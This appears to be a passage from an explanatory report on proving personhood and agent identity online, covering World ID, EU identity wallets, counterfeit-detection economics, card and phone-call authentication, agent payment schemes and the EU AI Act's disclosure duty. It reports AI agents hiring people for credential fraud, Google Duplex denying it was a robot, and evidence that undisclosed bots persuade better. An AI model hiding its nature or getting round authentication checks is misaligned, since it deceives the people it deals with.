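The third method is to measure the body. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a football-sized device called the Orb. According to World's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code, and checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. World still has to keep some record of earlier codes, or it couldn't recognise someone trying to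 enrol again. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that this record is encrypted so that the company can't read it.

Some regulators still objected. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and Brazil's authority told it to stop paying people for scans in January 2025. Other governments have imposed restrictions and later lifted them.

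World had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). That is under 2% of the billion it originally aimed for, and about one person in 450 worldwide. In October it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are a unique person. Without that visit, they can get only weaker proofs, such as one from a quick phone check.

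With so few people enrolled, a site that refused everyone without a World ID would lose almost all its customers. Adler and colleagues hope that honest users will choose to use credentials, so that not having one gradually becomes suspicious. They make this argument about people who vouch for their AI agents, but it should apply to people's own accounts too. The argument depends on credentials being easy to get, which they currently aren't.

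### Europe's identity wallets

The European Union could reach far more people than World has. Its law requires every member state to offer residents, by December 2026, at least one free digital identity wallet, an app that holds state-issued identity data. Each person's data must be unique within the member state. According to a European Commission paper cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), having this data would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as something limits its reuse.

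The wallets can't yet do what Adler and colleagues described. If the woman showed her identity data to two sites, they could tell it was the same data, even if she hid her name. Zero-knowledge proofs would fix this, but as of October 2026 the EU's reference wallet app had not switched them on. *Digital Wallets Age Verification*, a presentation from the web standards body W3C, calls their availability "far from assured". A site also has to register before it can ask a wallet for anything, under rules that apply from 24 December.

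Porcelli proposes a way to avoid both problems. One registered issuer would check the wallet and then sign a batch of tokens without seeing them, using a method that the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a sheet inside that the signer never reads. The woman's browser would spend one token each time it started a session at a participating site. The site would recognise the issuer's signature, but even the issuer could not tell whose token it was.

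If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* gives each person *k<sub>i</sub>* tokens a month, the number of different visitors one person can pretend to be on that site in a month is at most

*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> + *k*<sub>3</sub> + …

With three issuers and five tokens from each, the limit is 15, but the current design doesn't yet enforce it. The issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and users could delete that pseudonym, make another and collect five more tokens each time. The designers have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement for later.

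### Lending a credential to an agent

Even a perfect credential shows only that a person obtained it. The woman could join the dating site with her own credential and then let an agent write all her messages. Adler and colleagues accept this, and point out that a site that bans the practice would have to look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. Looking for such signs is a form of inspection and has all the same problems.

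The credential does limit scale, because a fraudster with one credential can run only one dating profile instead of a thousand. For some businesses this is enough. World's Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified people. A band that wants to stop touts may not mind whether a fan or the fan's agent buys the tickets, provided each fan gets only a fair share.

The limit fails if people sell or rent out their credentials, and there is good evidence that some do. Idena, a small system with several thousand members, tried to verify people by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled about 40% or more of its accounts. Most of these pools of accounts belonged to organisers who at best paid the participants for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire human workers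 for jobs that include credential fraud and getting past authentication checks, at a median price of $25.

The evidence about World is weaker. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World replied that the trade was in verified World IDs, not scans, and Biometric Update reported that World had detected several hundred cases of fraud. World has also paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* describes criticism that this targeted people in low-income countries. Someone who enrolled only for the money has little reason to refuse a second payment for the credential.

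The privacy rules make a bought credential more valuable. Suppose one costs $30 and a scam profile earns $20 before the site bans it. A buyer who uses the credential on one site loses $10. But sites can't compare nullifiers, so a ban on one has no effect on the others, and a buyer who uses it on 20 sites takes in $400 for the same $30. Linking the bans would stop this, but it would also let the sites link everyone else's accounts.

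World has tried to make its IDs harder to sell. A seller can reclaim an ID by visiting an Orb again, so a buyer can't be sure of keeping it. World also introduced Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the picture taken at enrolment and, according to The Defiant, is meant to stop people from using a stolen or purchased ID. Both measures work better against sales than rentals, because a willing accomplice can take the selfie whenever the app asks and hand the account back to the agent. World conceded in a blog post quoted by The Block that its precautions were not a complete safeguard.

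Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify many accounts, much as bot operators already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. A strict limit of one account per credential would at least reduce the number of accounts an operator could verify with each rented credential.

Video calls are an exception, because the site can check the person and the conversation together. According to Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026), its system for Zoom checks that the picture from the Orb, a live selfie and the video that others on the call see all match. This might have exposed the fake finance chief in the Hong Kong fraud, if the company had required it. But the check doesn't cover the sound, and it confirms who somebody is, so it gives up the anonymity that personhood credentials are supposed to protect.

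### Agents with a person behind them

Since people will lend their credentials to agents anyway, some companies now help them do it openly. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person vouch for an agent. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes it as helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". World later opened AgentKit to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained.

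Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, accepts these proofs. The operator first verifies themselves at an Orb and enters the address of a cryptocurrency account in a register called AgentBook. Before each request, the agent signs a short message with that account's secret key. Browserbase checks that the message has not expired, uses the signature to work out which address signed it, and looks that address up in AgentBook. If any check fails, the agent gets a standard browser instead of a premium one.

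The result shows that a verified person registered the account. Like a signed request, it doesn't show that the person approved what the agent is doing. It may also be less private than the login on the dating site. If an agent uses the same address at several services, those services can compare their records and recognise the agent.

The main benefit for a shop would be that it could set limits per person, such as one free trial each, however many agents someone runs. The identity company Okta is planning a product called Human Principal that could enforce such limits, with World ID as one way for people to verify themselves. World and the software company Vercel also let developers make an agent stop until a person verifies themselves. This is better evidence that a human was involved at that moment, though the person may approve without reading.

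### Who loses out?

Adler and colleagues cite a figure of about 850 million people who have no official identity document, and refugees can find it especially hard to get or keep one. A credential based on EU wallets would exclude anyone outside the scheme and anyone without a suitable phone. Adler and colleagues suggest that services make credentials optional, for extras such as a verified badge, and that issuers offer ways to get one without documents. But a site that doesn't require credentials also lets in agents that have none. A badge may be enough on a dating site, where users can choose whom to talk to, but it would do little to help a shop limit free samples to one per person.

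Cryptography can prevent much of the surveillance an issuer might carry out. The issuer doesn't see the logins, so it has no browsing history to sell or hand over. But an issuer that keeps no link between people and credentials can't easily tell which credential to cancel when somebody loses a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly, so that a lost one is soon useless. In Porcelli's scheme, a government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens and how often, though not where they used them. And no credential stops a site from recognising a visitor by her browser or network address.

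People may also speak less freely if they don't trust the credential system. Adler and colleagues worry that readers will dismiss posts from people without credentials, and that a hostile government could discredit its critics by refusing to issue them one. They reply that without credentials, sites overwhelmed by AI agents may start demanding passports from everybody, which may be worse. A personhood credential reveals much less than a passport, so this argument is persuasive for sites that already ask for identity documents, but less persuasive for a forum that currently asks for nothing.

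Finally, a single issuer could shut someone out of much of the web. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. A site that accepted credentials from three issuers would let a determined user open three accounts, which they consider far better than a hundred. Having several issuers would not protect users from the sites, though. Today someone banned from a site by mistake can usually open another account, and a working credential system would take that option away.

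The companies that build AI agents also have an interest in the outcome. Two of the 2024 proposal's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive stands to gain through World if agents make proof of personhood necessary. The paper discloses the connection and states that it does not endorse World ID.

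## Who checks the mark, and who pays when it is false?

A credential or signature protects a business only if somebody checks it. Checking takes time and money, and people mostly do it when they would otherwise bear the loss.

Cash has the simplest rule. Whoever holds a fake note when it is detected bears the loss. If a shop takes a false £20 note and its bank spots it, the bank keeps the note and pays the shop nothing, and the customer who spent it has usually gone. This is hard on a cashier who was fooled, but it gives everyone who accepts cash a reason to check it.

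### How hard do people look at a banknote?

*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) builds a model around this rule, in which forgers choose how good to make their fakes and everyone else chooses how carefully to check.

Someone who is offered a fake loses money only if he misses it and the next person, or a bank, then catches it. Let *k* be the share of offered notes that are fake, *v* the chance that he spots a fake, *d* the chance that the next recipient does, and *V* the face value. His expected loss per note is

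*k*(1 − *v*)*dV*.

A person who is handed a note checks it more carefully until the extra effort is no longer worth the money it saves. The American data imply that someone who took $100 notes without looking would lose only about a quarter of a cent per note on average. The *d* in the formula also means that how carefully one person checks depends on how carefully everyone else does. Where nobody refuses fakes, as in Somalia, there is no reason to look for them.

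Better fakes cost more to make but pass more often. New forgers enter the business until it stops being profitable, which happens when

*NpV* = *C* + *qL*.

As before, *N* is the number of fakes, *p* the proportion that pass and *qL* the expected cost of punishment. *C* is the cost of making the fakes at the chosen quality. This condition determines how carefully people must check. The number of fakes then settles at the level that makes that much care worthwhile. If fakes became rarer, people would stop checking and forgery would become profitable again.

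In the model, people neither forge nor check the lowest-value notes. As face value rises, forgers make better fakes, but the care people take in checking rises faster than the quality of the fakes, so a smaller share of them pass. Fakes become rare again among notes of very high value.

Quercioli and Smith tested this mainly on US Secret Service records from 1995 to 2004, which covered 8.5 million fakes found in circulation and 5.6 million seized beforehand. Their figures imply that about two-thirds of fake $5 notes got into circulation, compared with a little over a third of fake $100 notes. If all fakes cost the same to make, the $100 fakes should have passed only a twentieth as often as the $5 ones. The actual gap was smaller because forgers made the $100 fakes better. Nearly three-quarters of the $100 fakes found in circulation were of high quality, compared with under 3% of fakes below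 $50.

The rate of fakes in circulation rose with the value of the note, from about 2 per million for $1 notes to 72 for $20 notes and 81 for $100 notes. The predicted fall for the most valuable notes appears in Europe, where the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200. It doesn't appear in the American data, perhaps because no American note is valuable enough.

The best evidence that people check money more carefully when more is at stake comes from the fakes they miss. Commercial banks send surplus and damaged notes to the Federal Reserve, which finds several million dollars' worth of fakes among them each year. The Federal Reserve's share of all the fakes found was highest for $1 notes, even though these fakes are the crudest, and fell steadily up to $50. People let bad $1 fakes through because they hardly look at them. The share rose again at $100, which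 Quercioli and Smith attribute to commercial banks missing the best fakes, although their model assumes that banks detect fakes equally well at every denomination.

In the model, a feature that is easier to check lets people catch more fakes with less effort. After Canada added new colours to its notes in the 1970s, the rate of fakes in circulation temporarily fell by 93–99%. Heavier penalties also reduce forgery, but people respond by checking less.

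### The chip and the shopkeeper's bill

For a long time, card payments followed a different rule. When a criminal used a copied card in an American shop, the cardholder's bank usually paid, provided the shop had followed the procedures. The card's magnetic stripe held the same data for every purchase, so a thief who read it once could write it onto a blank card. The cashier was supposed to compare the customer's signature with the one on the card, but a forger could sign the card himself, and the shop had little to gain from checking carefully.

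A chip replaces this inspection with a calculation. It uses a secret key to compute a new code for each purchase from details such as the amount. The bank can check the code, and a thief who records it can't use it for the next purchase. In countries that introduced PINs with the chip, the PIN also replaced the signature. American card networks mostly kept the signature, then stopped requiring it in 2018.

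Chips only help if shops buy machines that read them. In October 2015 the American card networks made shops without chip readers bear the loss when a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used it there. If the shop had a reader but the bank had never issued a chip card, the bank still paid. A shop that expected to lose $2,000 a year to copied cards now had a good reason to spend $500 on a reader.

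Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American merchants with chip readers fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. It fell less across all merchants, because criminals could take copied cards to shops that still used the magnetic stripe. Petrol stations were an obvious choice, since the card networks gave them until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps.

Criminals also moved online, where a buyer types in the card number and the chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud went up. Some of the remote increase must reflect the growth of online shopping, but stolen card numbers had clearly become harder to use in person, while thieves could still use them online.

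### Robocalls with top marks

American phone companies now sign caller numbers, but the company that signs a call doesn't bear the loss if the call is a scam. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes the system, which is called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key, and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

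The grades show how much the signing company says it knows:

- **A:** it knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** it knows its customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- **C:** it can vouch for neither, often because the call came from another network.

Only 54.8% of calls carried signatures in August 2026, though that was a record, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. TNS (2025), another supplier, put the share at 84% for traffic between the biggest American carriers in the first half of 2025. The signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature.

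In July 2026 the companies that signed the most robocalls gave almost all of them an A, the top grade, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). In August they still gave most an A, and 27% a C.

Some of these grades may be correct, since a fraudster can rent a phone number and an A means that the caller may use the number. Phone companies give others carelessly or dishonestly. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number. In January 2024, Lingo Telecom carried calls to New Hampshire voters in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. It gave the calls an A, although they showed a false number, because a customer had made a general promise to use only its own numbers.

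Phone companies are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity", according to the identity company Numeracle, which the FCC quotes. The culprits don't seem hard to find. In an analysis by ZipDX, also cited by the FCC, 25 of the nearly 11,000 companies on the official register accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. But the next company in the chain also earns money from those calls. SK Teleco kept sending scam calls through other networks after investigators had repeatedly told those networks where the calls came from.

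The FCC proposed in May 2026 requiring every phone company to investigate the companies whose calls it accepts, including their owners and any past regulatory trouble. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer justify an A. The rule would make careless signing more expensive. The person who answers the phone still has the most to lose, and usually can't tell how well anyone checked the caller.

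### The padlock on a fraudulent website

Web browsers check a site's certificate automatically. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular web address. Signed AI agents depend on this system too, because a shop uses it to confirm that it has downloaded an operator's keys from the operator's real site.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses in Iran. Most browsers accepted it because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but kept it quiet. The attack came to light in late August because Google's browser, Chrome, already had a list of acceptable keys for Google's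 sites and warned an Iranian user.

Browser makers, who had no revenue to lose by it, stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Phone companies could likewise stop accepting a careless signer's calls, but they would lose the revenue those calls bring in.

Google engineers then designed public logs that record certificates and let outsiders detect any attempt to remove an entry. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates it never asked for, though the logs don't prevent false certificates from being issued. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Google has staff to watch the logs, but a shoe shop probably relies on a monitoring service, if it checks them at all.

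Fraudsters can get a genuine certificate, often free, for any address they control, including a misspelled version of a bank's address. The security company PhishLabs found that 84% of phishing sites had certificates by the end of 2020. For years, browsers showed a padlock next to the address of a site with a certificate, and many people took it to mean that the site was safe. Google found that only 11% of people in a study understood the symbol correctly, and Chrome dropped it in 2023.

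### Three ways to sign an agent's purchase

The companies building payment systems for AI agents can copy both the good and bad parts of these arrangements. As of late 2026, they have made an agent's identity fairly easy to check but kept much of the old system for deciding who pays when that identity is false.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs its request to the shop, using the same basic method as other signed web requests. The law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* that the agent can also send signed data linking it to an existing customer and to the payment details. In July 2026, Visa announced that agents had made live purchases from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 banks and other issuers, according to TinyFish's *When the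 First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent, so a stolen token should be useless to any other agent. The shop's web-security company can check the agent's identity for the shop through Web Bot Auth. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander made what they called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated bank, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

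Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on the user's permission, using two signed records called mandates. One covers the purchase details and the user's consent, and the other approves a specific amount. They serve much the same purpose as the delegation credential for the running shoes. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards.

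The table draws mainly on Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by a company that sells dispute software to merchants.

| Scheme | Signed or protected | Who checks | Who bears a disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request, customer data and payment details | The shop | Ordinary card rules decide, though Visa also makes the cardholder responsible for a registered operator's actions |
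| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's request, and a token tied to the agent | The shop's web-security company and Mastercard | Ordinary card rules decide |
| Google Agent Payments Protocol | The purchase details and the amount | The shop and the payment companies | The protocol doesn't say, so it depends on the payment method |

### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

Suppose the agent spends £140 and the woman disputes the charge. Her bank would normally refund her and may then recover the money from the shop through a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), on American card payments, explains that the shop can contest the chargeback if it has enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

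Visa's rules from October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered operator's agent does, as if she had paid herself, but they also require the agent to stay within the limits she set. They contain no special procedure for disputes, so if she complains that she received the wrong item, the case goes through the usual process. Chargeflow expects the shop to lose unless it can show that the order matched both her instructions and its own listing.

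American law doesn't fit agents well either. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by another law firm, Goodwin, treats the law between customers and their banks as largely settled. If a customer gives an agent access to her bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even when it exceeds her instructions. With a credit card, she can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the shop bears that loss. FBT Gibbons calls the rule on bank transfers a gap, because it leaves customers without protection they have for other electronic payments. Regulators have not yet applied these rules to AI agents, so the law may be less settled than Goodwin suggests.

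Liability is easier to assign in cases of outright fraud. If a thief's agent uses a stolen card through a card network's agent programme, with a token and proper authentication, the cardholder's bank typically bears the loss. If the agent types the stolen number at the checkout, the shop typically bears it. This resembles the 2015 chip rule and gives shops a reason to prefer recognised agents. However, Chargeflow warns that a valid agent signature doesn't shift the loss by itself, so a shop that checks signatures but doesn't use the rest of the programme may gain some evidence but still bear the loss.

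Online shops already have another way to pass fraud losses to the bank, a check called 3-D Secure. The bank looks for signs that the customer is present, including her typing rhythm and a familiar device, and may send a code to her phone. A legitimate agent running in a data centre looks suspicious and may be unable to receive the code, so the bank can block a purchase the customer wanted.

The operator is usually best placed to prevent an agent's mistakes, but the card networks' rules don't make it pay for them. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check her bags in again. The booking follows all her instructions but is useless. She may have a contract claim against the operator, but a court would have to work out what she asked for and what she could reasonably expect. Dispute files have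 no standard place for that evidence. Visa requires an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days, but TinyFish points out that the confirmation shows what the agent bought but not why.

American Express has gone furthest in protecting customers. In April 2026 it announced cover for eligible cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistake, though it didn't say whether shops would have to contribute. In Quercioli and Smith's model, people take less care when something else protects them, so customers with this cover may give their agents vaguer instructions.

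OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026 for some American subscribers. The user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and has to approve it again if an important detail changes. This leaves much less room for dispute, but it also makes the agent less convenient. Under its terms, OpenAI still doesn't fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

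Shops could respond by refusing agents. Visa and Mastercard monitor merchants with too many disputes, and an agent's mistake counts like any other. In Chargeflow's made-up example, a shop has a dispute rate of 0.6% on ordinary orders and 6% on agents' orders. If agents place a fifth of its orders, the overall rate is

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%.

That is above the 1.5% ratio at which Visa's monitoring can begin in several regions, although Visa calculates its ratio differently and also requires a minimum number of cases.

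An agent may also pay with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents do this without a card network. The payment settles at once, with no right to a chargeback. If the woman's agent sent £140 this way, she would have to persuade the shop or the operator to return it.

A bank can return £140 to a shopper, but a refund may not be enough for public services because it can't restore a tenancy that an agent gave up by mistake. Loosemore thinks the early payment schemes show how signed instructions, tight limits and good records might fit together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits or housing.

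## What must an agent disclose by law?

Most operators can choose whether their agents sign requests or carry credentials. But since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI. This requirement had no grace period for older systems, unlike the rule on marking AI content.

The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. The provider may or may not also operate the agents it sells.

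The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, apply the rule to agents in paragraph 31. An agent that can interact with people while it books, negotiates or buys must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. When providers can't predict whom an agent will meet, as is often the case, they must design it to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

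The requirement to name the person behind an agent has a weaker legal basis than the requirement to disclose that it is AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines add the naming requirement because people need to know who authorised the agent and who is responsible for what it does. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider whose agent discloses that it is AI but won't name its user could argue that it has obeyed the law. The law firm William Fry still expects the guidelines to shape supervision from the start (*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026).

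### An email to a small hotel

Suppose the woman with the running shoes wants three nights at a small hotel that charges €120 a night. Her agent emails the owner and offers €95. To comply with the guidelines, the email could begin:

> This message comes from an AI agent acting for Maria Keller.

"I am Maria Keller's assistant" would not be enough, because a human assistant could write the same thing. The guidelines treat the word "assistant" as ambiguous. They also reject notices that appear only in terms and conditions, which the hotel owner would never see. A hidden watermark would not be enough either, because the owner has no detector to read it, though it might satisfy the separate duty to mark AI content.

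The notice must come no later than the first contact. One prominent notice is usually enough, but it must reach each new person. If the owner goes home and the night receptionist takes over the haggling, the receptionist must be told too, so it is simplest to label every email. The agent must also say that it is AI whenever somebody asks or seems confused about it.

If the agent says nothing, its provider is responsible. The woman isn't responsible, because Article 50(1) puts no duty on users. A travel agency that used the same agent for its customers wouldn't be responsible either, unless it had built the agent itself or had both retrained someone else's and run it under its own name, which would make it a provider.

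### "Don't tell them you're an AI"

The woman may tell the agent not to reveal that it is software, because she worries that the owner will then bargain harder. The guidelines have no specific rule for this, but their general rules make the answer fairly clear. Providers must build disclosure into the agent's design and make sure that people are informed no matter who is using the system. The agent should therefore add the label anyway or refuse to send the email. If it obeys her, the provider has probably broken the law.

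She can easily avoid this by asking the agent for a draft, reading it and sending it herself. The guidelines exclude AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. They warn companies not to abuse this exclusion, which doesn't apply merely because a human could have stepped in. But the hotel can't tell from the email whether she read it carefully or approved it without looking.

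### When can an agent stay silent?

Agents don't have to disclose anything in background exchanges with other AI systems if the output is not meant to reach a person. If the hotel used its own AI agent to handle the whole booking, the two agents could negotiate without labels. But the woman's agent usually can't tell who reads a hotel's inbox, and it may well be a person, so the agent should include the label.

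When the agent buys the running shoes through the shop's checkout, however, it normally doesn't interact with a person, so the order probably doesn't trigger the duty. The shop could sell to many agents without receiving a single disclosure. The duty would begin if the agent opened a chat with a member of staff to ask for a refund. Article 50(1) protects people from mistaking software for a person, but it does little to help website owners identify which of their visitors are software.

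Providers can also skip the notice if it is obvious that the other party is AI. It must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect member of the likely audience, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does an AI character in a single-player video game. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. This seems right, given how often people in Turing tests pick the model as the human. A polite email about a hotel room would almost never qualify for the exception.

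### Proving who sent the agent

Anyone can type "acting for Maria Keller" at the top of an email. Without some way to check it, the name is about as unreliable as a user-agent string, which the sender can set to anything.

In a footnote, the guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets, and the business wallets the EU plans to add, could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and what it may do. The hotel could then check that the agent had the woman's authority. This is only a suggestion, and the guidelines call for verifiable identity only "to the extent feasible". A hotel would also have to register before it could request data from a wallet, which seems a lot of trouble for one booking.

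Some users will have good reasons to withhold their names. Under English law, a human agent can often negotiate a contract without revealing that they have a client, which helps a buyer whose name would push up the price. The guidelines make no such allowance for AI agents.

### Who enforces the duty?

Which authority enforces the rules depends on who made the model inside the agent. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility since July 2026 for AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. OpenAI's agents would fall into this group. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, a national market surveillance authority is responsible.

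Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

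Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The AI Office has a public tool for complaints about the systems it supervises, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But to choose the right authority, the hotel owner would have to know who made the agent and whose model it used, and an undeclared agent doesn't give her that information.

In some countries there may be no national authority to write to. EU governments had until August 2025 to appoint one, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission whom the public should contact. An undated list on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also shows eight, three of them awaiting final approval. Denmark still had no supervisor when the rules took effect, because the bill to create one had lapsed at the March election. In B.T.'s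 *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), the chair of Denmark's data ethics council complained that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to report it. A Danish hotel owner with a suspicious email would have had the same problem. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) warned in March that even once every country has an authority, some may be much stricter than others.

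No case under Article 50(1) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office has been busy with the companies that make the largest models, and sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The procedural rules for its cases against AI systems were still in draft that month (Future of Life Institute, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Four months is a short time to open a case, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how strictly anyone will enforce the duty.

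### What disclosure costs

Operators may have a strong reason to hide that their agents are AI. The best-known evidence is a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2019. More than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from either a person or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as the company's skilled staff and four times as well as its inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

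Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it performed the same. Disclosing later in the call did less damage to sales, but EU law rules this out because it requires the notice by the first contact.

The effect also appears outside sales calls. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that passed as human were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners knew they were bots. The secrecy arguably benefited both sides, which makes it harder to say whom the deception harmed.

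Disclosure can help too. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people in a health interview were less afraid to reveal personal information to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer, rather than a person, controlled it. All three experiments predate today's agents, and people who now use AI every day may react less strongly. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop in sales among customers with experience of AI.

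Still, the incentive could outweigh the fine. Suppose the start-up with a turnover of €2 million earns an extra €50,000 a year by hiding that its sales agent is an AI. The largest possible fine is €60,000. If the fine is the company's only concern, secrecy is profitable unless the chance of receiving the maximum in a given year is more than five in six. An order to withdraw the agent would probably be a stronger deterrent.

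### From red flags to shibboleths

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing's Red Flag" law that would require autonomous systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction, much as the AI Act now does. The name refers to a Victorian rule that someone had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag.

Two years later, Google demonstrated Duplex, a phone assistant that booked appointments and said "um" and "uh" like a person. In tests by *The New York Times* in 2019, it claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) used this case to argue that every autonomous AI should have to identify itself if a person or another machine asks. The AI would answer with a shibboleth, a cryptographic token that identified the product and, for an agent that learns, recorded its ownership and training history.

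Requiring disclosure only on request would avoid cluttering every conversation with notices, but it relies on the person being deceived, such as the hotel owner, to suspect something and ask. A dishonest agent could also withhold the token, and its absence would prove no more than a missing signature on a web request does. The Stanford researchers worried about the opposite fraud too, in which human callers pretend to be bots to avoid blame.

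### California, China and a Senate bill

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

The law would probably not help the hotel. It requires an intent to deceive, so an agent that simply doesn't mention that it is AI may be within the law. It covers communication on public-facing websites and apps, which may not include private email. It defines a bot as an account whose activity comes almost entirely from software, so an agent that uses the woman's ordinary email account might not count. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under unfair-competition law, but brought no publicly known case in the disclosure law's first five years. A prosecutor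 would have to prove that software wrote the messages and that the person behind it intended to deceive.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to publishing platforms as well as to the companies that generate content. Those companies must add labels people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Social media and other publishing platforms must then check for the hidden labels. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds one, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform detects other signs.

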